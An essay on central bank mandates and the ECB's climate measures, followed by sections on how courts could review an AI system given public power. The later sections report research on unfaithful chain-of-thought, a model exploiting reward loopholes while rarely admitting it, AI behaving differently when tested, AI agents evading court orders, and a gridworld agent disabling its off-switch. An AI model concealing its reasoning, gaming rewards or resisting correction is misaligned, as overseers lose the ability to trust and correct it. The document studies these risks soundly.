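The first row matters most in practice because the ECB can often reach the same inflation rate in several ways. But economists can rarely show that two portfolios have exactly the same effect on inflation, so the ECB could usually find a monetary reason for the one it preferred.

In a December 2022 speech published by the ECB (2022), the speaker argued that the European Climate Law, which commits the EU to climate neutrality by 2050, does not bind the bank directly. If it did, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament could use ordinary legislation to give the bank new objectives, which requires a treaty change. But the speaker added that ignoring the law would violate the treaties, because Article 11 applies to all EU policies. The ECB therefore accepts a legal duty to consider the climate but claims wide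 freedom from legislators in deciding how to act.

A court could check whether the ECB had considered the climate effects of a programme and explained its choice, as judges already do with other relevant facts under manifest-error review. It could hardly order the ECB to reach a given level of emissions, because no text sets one for a central bank. "Shall" is therefore better read as imposing a duty, provided that the duty is to consider and explain. If it imposed no duty, the word would have no effect, and the ECB could ignore half of a sentence that the member states ratified.

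The treaty lets member states and EU institutions sue the ECB for failing to act, but none appears to have done so over climate change. A private group can use that procedure only if the ECB failed to adopt an act addressed to that group, so it would need a sympathetic national court.

### The market neutrality argument

Before the tilt, the central banks bought corporate bonds roughly in proportion to what was available on the market, an approach the ECB called market neutrality. The ECB wanted to lower borrowing costs in general without favouring one industry over another, and it could point to the treaty, which requires it to act in line with an open market economy and an efficient allocation of resources.

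The rule is not neutral between companies, however, because some industries issue far more bonds than others. Suppose companies have €100 billion of eligible bonds outstanding, and carbon-intensive firms in energy, utilities and heavy industry issued €60 billion of them while producing only 30% of these companies' output. A central bank that spends €10 billion in proportion to the market will buy €6 billion of bonds from the carbon-intensive firms. If it bought in proportion to output, it would buy €3 billion. Software and service firms borrow less on the bond market, so they gain less from the purchases.

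Critics add that market prices are distorted. A company that emits carbon dioxide does not pay for all the damage it causes, so its bonds look safer and its investments more profitable than they would if it did. A central bank that copies the market repeats this distortion. *Climate change and the ECB mandate* argues that the principle might need reform, and that climate action reinforces the ECB's independence instead of threatening it.

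The critics are right that no portfolio is neutral in every respect, but that doesn't settle which other portfolio the ECB should buy. If it corrects for carbon, it could also correct for other damage that prices leave out, such as water pollution or the harm tobacco does to health, and each correction would move credit from some firms to others. Governments can tax emissions and answer to voters for the result. Market neutrality gave the ECB a simple rule that outsiders could check, and any replacement needs to be about as clear. The tilt was only partly clear, because the ECB published its scoring criteria but not each company's score.

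### The risk that climate measures exceed the mandate

A central bank that does more for the climate also gives its opponents a new argument. If judges classify a measure by its aim, a programme meant to reduce emissions is environmental policy, which the ECB has no power of its own to make. Property owners, oil firms or German voters could then argue that the ECB had exceeded its powers, as others did over its purchases of government bonds.

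Changes in the ECB's wording have reduced this risk. In July 2022 it said its measures were meant partly to improve risk management and partly to "support the green transition", and its president, Christine Lagarde, spoke of "fighting climate change". By 2026 its officials were stressing the climate's effects on the economy. In *Climate, nature and monetary policy*, Lagarde (2026) says governments "carry the primary responsibility" for tackling climate change. GRC Report's *ECB’s Elderson Signals Climate Risk Is No Longer Optional for Banks* quotes Elderson making a similar point, that the ECB does not set climate policy but must account for its effects.

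There is good evidence that these effects matter for price stability. *Climate change and monetary policy* (Lane, 2026) reports an estimate that the heatwave of summer 2025 added 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to unprocessed food prices in the euro area within a year. ECB staff also expect a new EU carbon price on transport and heating to add about 0.2 percentage points to inflation in 2028. Including such effects in forecasts is part of a central bank's ordinary job, but it does not justify steering credit away from companies that emit carbon.

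### The climate factor

The ECB justifies its newest measure by the need to protect itself from losses. Like the Fed, it lends banks less than their collateral is worth, and the difference is called a haircut.

The usual haircuts are based on past prices, which are of little use for estimating losses from a sudden carbon tax or a new technology that ruins an old industry. The ECB therefore announced in July 2025 that it would add a climate factor, which further reduces the value it assigns to some collateral. It has applied this factor to bonds of non-financial companies since 15 June 2026. According to *Climate factors* (Broeders and Gybas 2026), the ECB first gives each bond an uncertainty score by multiplying the loss that a climate shock would cause in the company's sector by measures of the company's exposure and the bond's vulnerability.

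On 24 July 2026 the ECB (2026) decided to extend the factor to banks' loans to such companies, by the end of 2027 at the earliest, and disclosed that the reduction will never exceed 5%. Serrano Rodriguez, in *Climate-related risks and the future of collateral frameworks*, gives an example. A bank pledges a loan of €25,000 with a haircut of 27%, which leaves €18,250. If the borrower is highly exposed, the ECB multiplies this by 0.95, and the bank can borrow €17,337.50. The climate factor reduces the amount the bank can borrow by €912.50, compared with €6,750 for the ordinary haircut.

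Green Central Banking's *ECB expands its climate factor to shield the EU from climate-related shocks* (2026) reports that corporate bonds make up less than 2% of pledged collateral and the loans 29%. Even if all these bonds and loans received the maximum reduction, the banks' total collateral would lose less than 1.6% of its value.

This measure would be difficult to attack in court. Lending against adequate collateral is an express part of the ECB's task, and a lender may reasonably worry about what its security will be worth. The factor also makes polluters' bonds slightly less attractive, but the EU court held in *Weiss* that foreseeable side effects do not change the class of a measure. The court has also allowed the ECB, as a banking supervisor, to rely on a scenario that has no past example. A stronger challenge would examine whether the reductions match the estimated losses. If the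 ECB cut the value it assigns to coal bonds by far more than its own stress tests supported, its risk argument would look like a pretext. But the ECB will not publish the factors for individual loans, so outsiders will struggle to make that comparison.

The risk argument also limits how far the ECB can go to meet campaigners' demands. Some want it to exclude the worst polluters, much as the Bank of England planned to exclude bonds of companies that earn revenue from thermal coal mining, starting on 31 October 2026. The ECB can justify refusing an asset only if a larger haircut would not protect the ECB well enough.

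But a bank that cites risk should treat similar risks alike. Abdelli, Jackson and colleagues, in *The Nature of Sovereign Bonds as Central Bank Collateral*, argue that the factor's narrow scope is inconsistent with sound risk management, and propose extending it to government bonds, which make up about 10% of pledged collateral. Extending it would be consistent risk control but legally more dangerous, because the ECB would have to grade the climate policies of elected governments, and a bad grade could raise a state's borrowing costs.

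### Why the Federal Reserve stays out

The Fed has taken a much narrower view of its mandate. In January 2023 its then chair, Jerome Powell, said that the Fed was not and would not be a "climate policymaker", and that using monetary policy or supervision to promote a greener economy would be inappropriate without explicit legislation from Congress.

Two years later, on 17 January 2025, the Fed left the Network for Greening the Financial System, in which central banks and supervisors share research on climate risks. It had joined in December 2020. The Fed said the network's work had spread to issues outside the Fed's statutory mandate. The network has continued to grow, from eight members in 2017 to more than 150 in 95 countries, according to Lagarde. In October 2025 the Fed and two other American regulators also withdrew their principles on how large banks should manage climate-related financial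 risks.

The legal texts explain much of the difference. Congress gave the Fed no general duty to support other policies or protect the environment. An American version of ClientEarth's claim would therefore have had no equivalent of Article 11 to rely on, and the group would probably have lacked standing too.

But the Fed's withdrawal from the network, announced three days before Donald Trump returned to office, may owe as much to politics as to law. Like the ECB, the Fed lends against collateral and supervises banks, so it has the same interest in knowing whether a carbon tax or a flood could cause losses. Nothing in its mandate prevents it from studying that, and it had done so for four years as a member of the network. Powell's position is most persuasive on monetary policy, where a preference for green firms would redistribute credit without a vote in Congress.

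### New cases in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have filed a new climate suit against a central bank in 2025 or 2026. Campaigners have turned to other lenders. Milieudefensie's *Finance on trial* describes court cases against two commercial banks, BNP Paribas and ING. Milieudefensie is itself suing ING in the Netherlands. GlobalCapital's *Awareness of fossil fuel legal risk spreads across MDBs* reports that other groups have sent legal letters to development banks, citing the International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion on states' climate obligations.

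A case against a commercial bank could still affect monetary policy. Milieudefensie wants ING to stop financing large companies that harm the climate. Mooij (2024), in *Climate case against ING*, warns that a Dutch ruling could have serious consequences for the monetary union and might bypass the ECB's independence. The ECB relies on commercial banks to pass on its interest rates, so if courts decided which companies banks could lend to, a rate cut would no longer reach some companies. This concern is valid but easy to exaggerate, because laws on fraud, sanctions and capital already restrict whom banks may lend to, and the ECB sets its rates with those laws in place.

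The next ruling on the ECB's climate powers may come in a case brought by a bank that thinks the ECB does too much on climate. As a banking supervisor, the ECB fined the Spanish bank ABANCA €187,650 in November 2025 for failing to assess how far climate and environmental risks could affect it. ESG Today's *ECB Fines Crédit Agricole €7.6 Million for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations* reports a second, much larger fine. Neither bank appears to have challenged its fine, but each would have standing to do so in the EU courts because the ECB addressed the decision to it.

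## What would a court need in order to review an AI ruler?

An AI ruler is an artificial intelligence system with public power to make decisions, not only to advise. Judges who reviewed whether central banks had exceeded their mandates relied on a record of reasons, a person entitled to sue, evidence they could assess, and officials who would carry out their orders. No court appears to have reviewed an AI ruler, so most claims about how such a review would work are conjecture. But researchers have tested whether AI systems' explanations reflect how they reached their decisions, and the EU court has ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions about individuals.

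### Who wants to give AI systems public power?

Governments have mostly talked about automating officials' work. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law review article, cites an American official who was tracking DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, and told the Washington Post that its "end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines". It also cites a March 2025 report that Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, wanted AI to take over some of civil servants' work. Albania went further that September, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, though he remained responsible for it.

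O'Keefe and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI agents, which they define as systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, though they do not advocate AI rulers. Such agents could improve public services, and a government that refused them might fall behind its rivals. Officials may also need trusted AI systems to supervise other systems that people can no longer check unaided. O'Keefe and colleagues say an agent must demonstrably follow the law before it takes on sensitive government work.

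Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for an AI ruler modelled on an independent central bank. The closest precedent is the economist Milton Friedman's frequent remark that a computer could replace the Fed. But Friedman wanted to remove discretion from monetary policy by having the money supply grow at a fixed rate, whereas an AI ruler would have a great deal of discretion.

### Tucker's tests for delegation

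Paul Tucker, a former central banker, asked in his 2018 book *Unelected Power* when a democracy may hand power to officials whom voters cannot remove. Tucker (2023), in *Unelected Power*, a slide presentation on the same subject, lists three conditions:

- The public broadly agrees on the purpose.
- Politicians would have trouble keeping a commitment to it.
- The unelected body would not make big choices about who gains and loses, or about society's basic values.

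After public debate, the legislature should also set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. Tucker thinks that if a task cannot meet these conditions, delegating it to an independent body creates a legitimacy problem that nothing can remedy.

In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that expertise alone doesn't justify giving unelected bodies power, because they could publish advice for politicians instead. A better reason, he says, is that politicians break promises under short-term pressure. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, explains that this can happen even when politicians' goals stay the same. Tucker's argument undermines the most obvious case for an AI ruler. If an AI system forecasts inflation better than any economist, the government should publish its forecasts, but it has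 no reason yet to let the system set interest rates.

The table applies the three conditions to some tasks that a government might give to an AI system.

| Task | Is the purpose settled? | Would politicians break their promise? | Does it avoid big choices between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting interest rates to keep inflation at 2% | Mostly | Yes, especially before elections | Mostly, although savers and borrowers are affected differently |
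| Deciding benefit claims under detailed rules | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Deciding how generous benefits should be | No | Sometimes | No |

Only the first is a good candidate for independence, and human central bankers already do it. An AI system could decide benefit claims under a minister's control.

An AI ruler would also need a different way to keep its commitments. According to Tucker, officials keep their commitments because their reputations depend on it. An AI system has no career to protect, so its commitment would depend on who may retrain or replace it. A finance minister who could change its instructions overnight could get a rate cut a week before an election. But a ban on all changes would prevent anyone from correcting a badly written objective. The legislature would therefore have to protect the objective from ministers and keep the power to amend it, much as Congress does with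 the Fed's mandate.

Tucker also observes in *How the European Central Bank and Other Independent Agencies Reveal a Gap* that central banks can take the place of governments "tempted to pass the buck". Governments would face the same temptation with an AI ruler, perhaps more strongly if the public thinks a machine is neutral.

### Do an AI system's stated reasons explain its decisions?

The German court objected that the ECB had not explained why the side effects of its bond purchases were acceptable. An AI ruler would rarely fail to give an explanation, because language models can write pages of reasons for any decision. A court would need to know whether those reasons describe what produced the decision.

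Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. To test this, they often add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments of this kind, in which models never mentioned cues that influenced them, such as patterns in the position of the right answer.

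Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, published the best-known recent experiment in 2025. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained a model on six sets of tasks, each with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. It learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six sets it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

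Suppose an AI ruler distributes grants to towns, and in 100 cases the mayor's party changes the AI's decision. If the AI's stated reasons mention the party in 25 of those cases, a judge who reads only the reasons will miss the other 75.

Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems. Results also vary with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* cites a study that found three reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. However, that study used only one type of hint.

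Other researchers dispute what the hint tests prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used a similar method with three fairly small models. Each model first answered a question without a hint. The researchers then told it that a Stanford professor favoured a different, randomly chosen answer, and examined the cases where it switched to that answer. They argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model can also mention a hint that did not affect its reasoning, so checking for mentions of the hint can mislead in both directions.

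This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it would help an AI ruler less in court. A public body may leave minor points out of its reasons, but if it leaves out the one factor the law forbids it to consider, its reasons are useless to a judge even if everything else in them is true.

Under manifest-error review, the judge asks whether the evidence and stated reasons can support the decision, and can often answer without knowing what really caused it. But the objectives-and-instruments test depends on a measure's aim, and in doubtful cases the EU court has accepted the ECB's own description of that aim. Accepting an AI ruler's description would be a serious mistake unless someone had shown that its stated aims were reliable.

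Human committees can hide their motives too, and nobody has measured how faithful the ECB's published accounts are. But a court can question officials separately and read their emails, as the trial judge did in the AIG case. With an AI system, a court could instead have experts repeat the decision with one fact changed. Suppose an AI central bank's only stated reason for buying a state's bonds is to raise inflation. Experts run the decision 1,000 times with high government debt and 1,000 times with low debt, keeping everything else the same. If the system buys the bonds in 80% of the high-debt runs and 30% of the low-debt runs, debt is influencing its decision, and the judge has reason to suspect monetary financing.

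No court appears to have tested an AI ruler's aims in this way. To do so, a court would need the exact version of the system, its instructions and the data it had at the time, so the law would have to require the government to keep them. The system might also behave differently if it detected the test. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that unlawful behaviour will become harder to detect as AI systems become more capable of deception.

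### What the EU court requires of automated decisions

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain data about her equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough. The agency provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had met its obligation.

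The customer, whom the court papers call CK, sued again. The new court appointed an expert, who said CK needed at least her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that it was telling the truth.

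The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) answered the Austrian court's questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that EU data protection law gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions, covering the procedure and principles "actually applied". The agency therefore had to explain how it had in fact reached its result, however complex its system was. Sending the formula would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

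The ruling also requires a company that claims trade secrets to give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A court could treat an AI ruler's confidential files the same way.

But the right to an explanation covers only decisions based on a person's own data. A decision to set an interest rate or start a bond programme affects millions of people without using data about any of them, so the ruling does not help people challenge an AI ruler's most important decisions. The right is also slow to enforce. The EU court ruled more than five years after CK's first victory.

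An earlier EU ruling makes it harder for governments to avoid these duties by calling an AI system an adviser. *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that in 2023 the court treated a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a system whose recommendations officials almost always follow should count as making the decisions.

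### Who would be the defendant?

Someone refused a permit by an AI ruler could usually establish standing, because the refusal is a personal injury. A general measure would raise the same difficulties with standing as a bond programme. But under an AI ruler, even someone with a clear injury may have nobody to sue.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with an American prison. A prisoner needs a daily medicine to keep his sight. To punish him for an insult, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the treatment, and the prisoner suffers permanent damage. If the warden is human, a statute lets the prisoner sue him for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI system, the statute does not apply because the system is not a "person". The medical staff are not liable because the system deceived them, and in a state with strong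 immunity the prisoner cannot sue the government either.

Legislators could close this gap more easily than the others, by making a minister or public agency answer in court for everything the AI ruler does. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government directly if its lawless AI agents harm them. Another model is the German cases, in which voters sue their government and parliament for failing to act against the ECB.

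Having a defendant to sue would not guarantee lawful behaviour. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. They disagreed about whether the threat of damages would make private companies control their AI agents, but few disputed that this threat would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials. The state pays the damages from public money, and an AI system does not fear prison or disgrace.

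### Could judges assess the evidence?

Manifest-error review compares a decision with what a careful expert would do, so it stops working if an AI ruler is much better than the experts. Suppose the AI predicts inflation of 0.8% and every respected economist predicts 2%. The judge cannot tell whether the AI's forecast is a blunder or an insight. If the AI was right in 18 of the last 20 such disagreements, the judge has good reason to trust its forecast. But a good forecasting record does not show that the bond purchases the AI orders serve its mandate.

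Judges could still check how an AI ruler reached its decision, the kind of check the EU court made in the Munich microscope case. They could ask whether the AI had up-to-date figures, whether staff had warned it, and whether anyone had secretly changed its instructions. Complete logs might make these questions easier to answer than they are for a committee that meets in private.

Judges could appoint an expert to answer technical questions, as the Viennese court did for the credit formula. But a large AI model is far more complex than a credit formula, and even the model's designers cannot fully explain how it works. The court might therefore need its own AI system to examine the AI ruler, and it would have to know how far to trust that system. It could test the system by hiding 100 known breaches in old files and counting how many the system finds. This test might work, but it is not an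 established method.

### Who would carry out the order?

The German court could put pressure on the ECB because it could forbid the Bundesbank's officials to take part in the PSPP. O'Keefe and colleagues see a wider protection in governments' dependence on people. A head of state who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse to help. American soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, although the extent of that right is unclear. If AI agents replace these people, the protection weakens.

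O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a court could restrain what they call an AI henchman just by ordering the government to stop it from doing something. An AI henchman serves its principal (the person or body it works for) and obeys the law only when breaking it is too risky. Unless its designers have made it follow court orders, it will look for a way to achieve the forbidden result without getting its principal punished.

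Somebody else would then have to refuse to cooperate.

| Who or what could refuse | How it would stop the AI ruler | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians | They switch the system off or cut its access | Public services may depend on it |
| Staff who approve payments | They do not pay for purchases that a court has declared void | The government may automate their jobs too |
| Other AI agents | They deal only with agents certified as law-following | The certificate may be wrong |
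| Computer chips | They run only certified systems | The certificate may be wrong |

O'Keefe and colleagues propose the last two, and also suggest that courts could void an AI henchman's regulatory orders. This remedy is promising because an official order has effect only if others act on it. If an AI central bank orders €10 billion of bonds and a court voids the order, the staff who approve payments have no authority to release the money. They would have the same role as the Bundesbank's officials in 2020.

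A government that wants its AI ruler to remain subject to the courts should keep people at the points where its decisions take effect, such as payments and arrests. This would slow the system in an emergency, and the staff might start approving everything without thinking. No government appears to have tested this with an AI ruler.

### AI systems that obey the law by design

If too few people remain who could refuse an unlawful order, the AI system itself might refuse. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents would do this before entrusting them with power. The longer article proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. A law-following AI would be loyal to its principal but would refuse to break important laws, such as the constitution and the core of criminal law. Its designers would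 not translate each law into code, because current models can already read and reason about legal texts with some reliability. An agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law before taking a sensitive government post.

An AI system should arguably follow the law rather than moral values its developer chooses, because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. This argument is strong for an AI ruler, whose authority would come from a legal mandate.

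A law-following AI must first decide what the law requires. If it relies on its own judgment, it might reach conclusions that no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The limits on the Fed's emergency lending come close to being an example, because an appeals court vacated the only ruling on whether the Fed could take AIG's shares. The prediction can also depend on which court the AI chooses, as it would have in May 2020, when the EU Court of Justice and the German Constitutional Court disagreed about the PSPP.

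The article also raises objections to its own proposal. If a single judge could change how every government AI agent reads a law, one mistaken ruling would affect all of them at once, so the article suggests using randomly chosen panels of judges. Testing could also delay governments that need to adopt AI quickly.

One commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the proposal, asked why developers should encode law instead of what people want, arguing that a system that follows people's preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true of a personal assistant with one user, but the argument is weak for an AI ruler, because citizens want different things and the mandate records what their representatives agreed. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether the law has precedents, including one in Spain, for bearing duties without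 being a legal person, and whether developers can build law-following AI.

The technical doubt, whether training can make an AI obey the law, is more serious. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods often fail in leading models and don't strongly guarantee that advanced agents will obey. An AI that reads a statute correctly may also still break it when its principal tells it to.

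Even an AI that reliably followed the law would not replace a court, because it would be interpreting the limits of its own power, which the German judges did not want the ECB to do. A narrower requirement, that the system stop when a court tells it to, would be easier to test and more useful to judges. Testers could give the system 1,000 mock court orders, many of which conflict with its objective. If it obeyed them all, the testers could be 95% confident that it would disobey fewer than about 0.3% of such orders, provided that real orders resembled the mock ones and the system did not know it was being tested.

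## Can an AI ruler be kept to a scope when its actions affect everything?

Limiting a public body's scope depends on separating its intended effects from its side effects. The EU court, for example, let the ECB lower borrowing costs to keep prices stable and accepted the resulting savings for governments as an indirect effect. This distinction is easy to accept when the side effects are small. But an AI ruler that controlled something every household and firm needs could keep strictly to its task and still change people's lives more through side effects than through intended ones.

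### An AI system that sets electricity prices

In an imaginary country, parliament puts an AI system in charge of the electricity supply. The statute gives it one aim, to prevent power cuts, and one instrument, the price customers pay in each hour.

The country can run short of power on winter evenings. The system forecasts that at the usual price it would have to cut off 100 million kilowatt-hours of demand over the winter. It therefore raises the price from 20 to 40 cents per kilowatt-hour for four hours an evening on 100 days. People and firms use less, and the power stays on. If customers value each lost kilowatt-hour at €10, the system has spared them a loss of €1 billion.

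Customers still use 50 million kilowatts on average during those 400 hours, which comes to 20 billion kilowatt-hours. They pay €4 billion more for that power than at the old price. Households pay €2 billion of this, and a flat with electric heating might pay €400. Such flats become harder to let. Industry pays €1.4 billion. A steelworks that draws 100,000 kilowatts pays €8 million, and its owner considers moving it abroad. Hospitals, schools and other public bodies pay the remaining €600 million.

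The €4 billion goes to the owners of the power stations, so the country as a whole has not lost it. But elected governments normally decide on transfers of that size, through taxes and public spending. Here a system with no power to tax has moved four times as much money as the power cuts would have cost.

### Applying the central bank tests

A judge who classified the price rise by its aim would approve it, because the rise was meant to keep supply reliable, the statute lets the system set prices, and the effects on factories, tenants and budgets are indirect. Classifying by aim helps expose pretexts. If prices stayed high in summer, when the country had power to spare, or fell only in towns that supported the government, the judge could conclude that the system had some other aim. But the test would not stop a system that raised prices only to keep supply reliable, even if those prices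 drove the steelworks abroad.

Incidental effects are also hard to identify. Higher prices prevent power cuts by making customers use less electricity, and a factory that closes permanently uses none. Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük would treat an economic effect of an ECB measure as harmless if it is a necessary part of how the measure works. By the same reasoning, factory closures could count as a necessary part of preventing power cuts.

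Parliament could write safeguards into the statute, such as a maximum price of 60 cents and a rule that similar customers pay the same. These would stop the system from charging €5 in a cold week or favouring one steelworks over another, but they would allow the doubling to 40 cents. A cap of 30 cents would roughly halve the extra cost to customers but bring back some of the power cuts. Parliament would have to choose the cap before it knew how cold the winter would be.

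Under manifest-error review, a judge could overturn a price calculated from an outdated list of power stations, or without counting a new cable from a neighbouring country. If the forecasts were sound, the judge would find nothing to correct. But the steelworkers object that the system put them out of work even though it was right about electricity.

Only a test that fully weighs side effects can address that complaint. Forecasters can usually tell a day ahead which evenings will be coldest. If the system doubled the price only on the 20 coldest, it might prevent 90 million of the 100 million kilowatt-hours of cuts, and customers would pay €0.8 billion extra instead of €4 billion. Doubling the price on the other 80 evenings too would prevent further cuts worth €100 million but cost customers another €3.2 billion. A court that followed the German judgment on the PSPP would make the system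 compare those two sums and justify its choice.

To make that comparison, the system needs values that its mandate does not contain. Suppose, leaving the transfer aside, that the 80 extra evenings also lead to 1,000 people losing their jobs. If the system values each job at €50,000, the loss is €50 million and the extra evenings look worthwhile, but at €200,000 the loss is €200 million and they do not. The statute on electricity supply does not specify which figure is right.

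Once the system has to count jobs, rents and public budgets, it will also have reason to hold electricity prices down for a large employer in a poor region, even if this causes more power cuts. It would then be making industrial and housing policy. If it were given numerical weights for jobs and rents, it would act on them every hour and become a judge of general policy. Its mandate would set almost no limits, because it would be allowed to weigh everything.

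Parliament could instead require the system to estimate side effects without letting it decide whether they are acceptable. Any measure likely to cost customers more than €1 billion a year might need a vote in parliament. The 20-evening plan would go ahead without one, but the 100-evening plan would need approval. This threshold is crude because several measures costing €0.9 billion each could add up, and a sudden cold spell might leave no time for a vote. But it would let elected politicians decide how much weight to give jobs when the costs are large.

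### Penalties for side effects

AI researchers have worked on a version of this problem for years. Designers train many AI systems to earn a high score, called a reward. If a system's reward depends only on supplying reliable electricity, the reward does not discourage it from harming anything else. Nobody can list every harmful side effect in advance, so some researchers have tried to penalise impact in general.

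Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start with a score for the AI's goal, *u*, and subtract its impact on the world, *R*, multiplied by a weight, μ:

*U* = *u* − μ*R*

To measure impact, they compare the world with the AI switched on to the world with it off. They would describe both worlds by millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. In one version, *R* is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values of these variables.

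If the only variable is whether the steelworks is open in five years, and the probability of that is 90% without the AI and 60% with it, *R* is 0.3. If preventing power cuts earns 1 point and μ is 10, the total is 1 − (10 × 0.3) = −2. The system would score higher by leaving prices alone, which earns 0.

Armstrong and Levinstein reported no experiments. They wrote that designers could start with a high μ and lower it until the AI did something useful, but that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They also warned that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggested exempting the AI's intended output from the penalty, which would still block other routes of influence but would not make the output itself safe. This would not help with the electricity system, because its output is the price that causes the side effects.

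Researchers at the AI company DeepMind tried to measure lost options instead. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the reachability of a state of the world is a number from 0 to 1, which is higher the sooner the agent can bring that state about. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline, and gains do not count:

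penalty = average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

If there were only four states and closing the steelworks cut the reachability of one from 0.8 to 0, the penalty would be 0.8/4 = 0.2. Losing two such states would double the penalty to 0.4. A simpler measure, whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred.

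Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals that the agent does not have to pursue. For each possible action, the agent estimates how well it could still achieve each of those goals afterwards, and compares this with doing nothing:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |value attainable after acting − value attainable after doing nothing|

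The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ × penalty ÷ scale, where λ sets how cautious the agent is and the scale is usually the total value attainable after doing nothing. If two auxiliary goals are worth 10 each after doing nothing, and 6 and 11 after the action, the penalty is 4 + 1 = 5 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses about 0.17 points. Gains are penalized as well as losses because an agent that gains power can be harder to correct. If only losses counted, the agent could disable its off-switch without penalty.

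### The choice of baseline

To penalize an agent for its impact, designers must choose what to compare the agent's world with. Both teams tested the options in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares.

| Baseline | Bad behaviour in a gridworld | Equivalent for the electricity system |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | It took sushi off a conveyor belt, so a hungry person could not eat it | It obstructs a new housing estate because the estate did not exist when it started |
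| The world if the agent had never acted | It saved a vase from breaking, collected its reward and put the vase back to break | It prevents power cuts and then causes similar losses to cancel its own impact |
| The world if the agent did nothing at this step | Neither of these | It ignores any side effect that a power cut would have caused anyway |

The last of these, stepwise inaction, worked best. Krakovna and colleagues found that with it, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided the bad behaviour in their main tests. Turner and colleagues ran five tests. An ordinary learning agent failed three of them, in one case by pushing a crate into a corner and leaving it stuck there. An agent that used attainable utility preservation and had a perfect model of its world passed all five. A version without that model still disabled its off-switch. The auxiliary goals could even be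 random, and five goals were enough.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, but Krakovna and colleagues had already described its main weakness. If an agent is driving a car with coffee in it on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spills the coffee anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. The electricity system has the same problem on a cold evening. If it does nothing, the power may fail and stop the steelworks, so a price that stops the steelworks looks harmless. A better baseline might be the price that a cautious human regulator would set. But somebody would have to decide what that price is, and that decision would already settle much of the country's electricity policy.

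These penalties also measure how large an effect is, but a court needs to know whether the system was authorised to cause it. For example, parliament might authorise the system to prevent national blackouts. Preventing one has a huge effect, so a penalty for impact would discourage it far more than unlawfully giving one favoured factory a €1 million discount, which has a tiny effect.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also objects that these methods protect the agent's own options. The electricity system might close the steelworks and still be able to attract a new one later by lowering its prices. It would have lost few options, but 1,000 families might already have moved away.

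### Side-effect research since 2025

These methods would be hard to extend from gridworlds to real economies. The researchers had simulators that showed exactly what would happen if the agent did nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues conceded that nobody could compute their exact measure for anything more complex than a gridworld. An objection in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) also applies to economies: impact measures require observable states, whereas advanced agents work in open-ended settings that nobody can observe completely.

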